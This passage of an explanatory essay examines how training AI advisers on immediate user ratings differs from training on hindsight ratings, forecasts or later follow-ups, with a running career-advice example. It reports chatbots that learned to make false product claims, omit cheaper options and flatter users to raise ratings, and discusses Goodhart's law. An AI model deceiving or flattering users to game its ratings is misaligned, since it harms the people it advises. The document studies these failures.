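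The researchers tested the method in a simulated online shop. The customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had three products to choose from. The chatbot could see every product's details, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a large downloadable model, played the customer and decided whether to buy. It then compared its conversations at two shops and picked the one with better service. In the hindsight version, it was told whether the product had the feature before it made this comparison. The researchers trained smaller models on 10,000 such comparisons.

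They scored the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. These are the results for one of the smaller models, Llama-2-7B, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training signal | Satisfaction rating | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
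| Hindsight ratings, outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, outcomes simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something unsuitable, yet they were very happy with the service. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the shop's details didn't list the television's resolution. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses produced the same pattern.

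The researchers also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for imaginary products with set requirements. Immediate ratings hardly differed, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. In the first group, 64 percent of buyers regretted their purchase, compared with 23 percent in the second. This is good evidence that hindsight ratings can reveal a fault that immediate ones miss, at least when the fault is a false statement that the buyer soon discovers.

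Hindsight training caused a different fault in one example. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. The customer was satisfied because they didn't know about the cheaper model. Our nurse can't compare her options either, because she never sees the life she would have had in the office. An adviser trained on simulated nurses' satisfaction could learn to leave out employer-funded training, because a contented nurse wouldn't know what she had missed. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the rater learns about every option. For careers, that would mean showing the rater both simulated lives.

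The larger problem is the simulator, because a career's outcomes can't be looked up in a table one step after the decision, as they can for a purchase in the shop. Liang and colleagues accept that long processes with many stages may need a more elaborate simulation. Although, as they point out, an adviser can't gain by misleading the user about the simulator's errors, it can still gain by recommending whatever the simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator leaves out nurses' back injuries, training will produce an adviser that recommends nursing to people with weak backs.

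### When the measure becomes the target

Ratings rose to 0.97 in the shop while customers did worse. An invented example shows how this can happen even if satisfaction normally goes with good service. A developer collects 1,000 answers to the nursing question. Of these, 990 are honest, with real values spread evenly from 0 to 80, and raters score each one correctly. The other ten flatter the worker, and raters give them 95 although they are worth 20.

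Across all 1,000 answers, the correlation between rating and real value is 0.95, because the ten flattering answers are too rare to lower it much. An evaluator could safely use these ratings to compare two advisers that seldom flatter. But a developer who trains a model to maximize its rating will get one that always flatters, and its answers will be worth half as much as the average honest answer.

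This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. A more thorough search for high scores is more likely to find the measure's mistakes. In the shop, one training method learned from a fixed set of conversations, while another kept generating new ones and seeking higher scores. With immediate ratings, the first method ended with a real benefit of −0.51 and the second with −0.71.

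Training an adviser on any substitute for the long-term outcome could make that substitute a less reliable predictor. Completing a degree may predict later earnings well among today's students, but an adviser trained to raise completion rates could do so by steering everyone to the easiest course, without raising their earnings. An adviser trained on a rubric could learn the stock sentences that earn points. Earlier trials therefore validate a surrogate only for the advice they tested. A developer who trains on the surrogate needs to check it again on the new model's answers, using a measure not used in training, and stop training when the two measures diverge.

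### Training on forecasts that have come due

A developer can avoid raters' opinions altogether by training on events whose results are already known. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with forecasts. They froze a collection of news articles at a past date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The model saw only the earlier articles and gave a probability *p*. Its reward was

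log *p* if the event happened, and log(1 − *p*) if it didn't

Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honest probabilities. If an event has an 80 percent chance, a forecast of 80 percent scores −0.50 on average and a forecast of 95 percent scores −0.64, because the rule heavily penalizes the 95 percent forecast when the event doesn't happen.

For each question the model made four forecasts, and training reinforced those that scored above their average. If the forecasts are 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent and the event happens, training reinforces the two highest, even if 70 was the most sensible figure. Over 5,120 questions, the effects of such luck should largely cancel out. All the events took place after the model's original training data ended, so it couldn't have learned the results from that data. Another AI model looked up what had happened, without seeing the forecasts.

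Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The original model did barely better than answering 50 percent to every question, which would have scored 0.25. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which scored 0.211. Training roughly halved the gap between the probabilities the model stated and how often the predicted events happened.

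Unlike ratings, these labels are real outcomes, but they arrive within days or weeks and concern politics, economics and company news. Turtel and colleagues trained the model to predict events that its forecasts could not influence. An adviser forecasts the results of choices that it helps to make, so rewarding it for accuracy could distort its recommendations. Suppose our worker has a 95 percent chance of keeping her office job for another year and a 60 percent chance of passing her first year of nursing. An honest forecast would score −0.20 on average for the office job and −0.67 for the degree. If the adviser were rewarded for its forecast about whichever option she took, it would learn to recommend the more predictable one. A developer could prevent this by training the forecasts separately and never rewarding the adviser for recommending an option because its outcome is easy to predict.

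Forecasting practice may still help an adviser judge how confident to be when somebody asks about dropout rates or pay. But it doesn't provide a training label for whether the person being advised would have been better off in the office.

### Asking people again later

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking consenting users, days or weeks after a conversation, how things went. Developers would first use the replies for evaluation, and would train on them only after checking them against outcomes that matter. Such a follow-up would reveal that the television wasn't 8K, and might reveal that a worker who resigned on impulse regretted it within days. But it would reach our nursing student before her first exam, too early to show whether her advice was good.

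People choose whether to reply, and the resulting bias is probably tolerable when a developer tests an adviser but not when training one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 workers are pleased with the advice. If 60 percent of the pleased workers reply and 30 percent of the others do, 360 of the 480 replies are favourable, or 75 percent. That figure is too high, but if replies about a rival adviser are biased in the same way, the test still ranks the two correctly. Suppose the developer then trains the adviser to raise the figure, and its manner changes, perhaps by making disappointed workers feel the matter is closed, so that their reply rate halves to 15 percent. The favourable share rises to 86 percent without anyone being better off.

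The developer could reduce the problem by assigning answers at random and counting missing replies against the adviser. Waiting longer to collect ratings would let people take more of the consequences into account, but even ratings given decades later can mislead, as the Cambridge-Somerville men's did.

### A mode trained for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose combining several signals in a separate mode that users can switch on. They would leave today's assistants as they are for summaries, code and other work that people can judge at once. In the new mode, a user would choose whether the model should carry out requests, think a problem through with her, or challenge her as a coach would. They report no trial of this proposal.

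The proposal's main example is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. Each time, the assistant says the other person is probably busy. Each reply is reasonable on its own, and a rater would approve of it, but weeks of such replies may keep the user from facing the likely answer. The proposal describes three ways to train on the whole series of replies, each requiring more resources than the last.

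| Signal | What it could score in the nursing conversation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Features of each reply that psychologists link to well-being | Whether the adviser sympathises with her boredom without thereby endorsing her plan | Whether such replies improve anyone's later life, which researchers still have to establish |
| A model that predicts the eventual result from part of a conversation | Whether exchanges like this one tend to end in less regret | Anything the prediction gets wrong |
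| Comparisons between whole series of conversations | Which of two series ended with the user clearer about what to do | Everything that happens after the comparison |

A developer can score the features in the top row immediately. Anderson and colleagues would use the second signal, a kind of critic, to add small rewards along the way, with a mathematical scheme that doesn't change which overall strategy is best. They note that this helps with assigning credit, but somebody still has to decide what the final result should be. Comparing whole series of replies avoids having to credit single replies, but it requires people to report back over time. No part of the plan measures outcomes in 2056, and if the developer defines the final result as less regret after two months, the adviser will learn to reduce regret at that point.

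They would also treat truthfulness, support and the user's control over the decision as separate targets, and set limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. Separate targets make it harder for charm to compensate for a false claim about nurses' pay. Goodhart's law still applies, since each target has its own exploitable mistakes.

Some critics would make all these changes in the product and leave training alone, for instance by offering a "coach" button that changes only the model's instructions. Anderson and colleagues reply that training a model for approval will continue to undermine such instructions. That is plausible, though OpenAI says its hurried change to GPT-4o's instructions mitigated much of the harm within hours. Others object that following people's lives is intrusive. The reply is that the data should be minimal and voluntary, and that companies already optimise for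 engagement without checking how this affects people. This is a stronger defence of a short survey than of collecting decades of tax and health records.

### The objection from paternalism

A developer who trains for long-term welfare has to decide what welfare is. Our worker might want an adviser that helps her write a resignation letter, but get one that keeps bringing up her pension. Critics fear that such a system would impose its makers' values and wear down people who disagree. It could also fail, since people who feel pushed often resist. Anderson and colleagues take the objection seriously and propose conditions to address it. The user switches the mode on, the adviser briefly explains any disagreement in terms of her stated goals, and she can overrule it or switch it off. They admit that some paternalism would remain, because the default and the names of the modes also steer people,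 and they want outsiders to audit those choices.

They can fairly add that training for approval isn't neutral either. It favours what a person wants to hear at the end of a conversation over what she may want next year, and nobody asked her whether she wanted that. For example, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study became less willing to apologise without having chosen to.

The conditions protect her well against nagging and pressure. If she has heard the reason once and still wants the letter, the adviser should write it. They protect her less well against influence she can't see. Training for satisfaction at 55 would affect which facts the adviser mentions first and how it describes night shifts, and she can't object to what it leaves out. Such training could also lead the adviser to raise her eventual satisfaction by persuading her to want less. Her priorities at 25 and at 55 led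 to opposite conclusions about nursing, so a developer who trains on the later rating has chosen between them for her before she asks her question.

Training the adviser on progress towards the goals she wrote down beforehand would be less paternalistic, because she chose them. If she wrote that she wanted a flat by 35, the adviser would have to tell her that this looks unlikely if she takes the degree. It could also tell her that many nurses come to care less about free evenings, if that is true, and let her decide how much weight to give to preferences she might later have.
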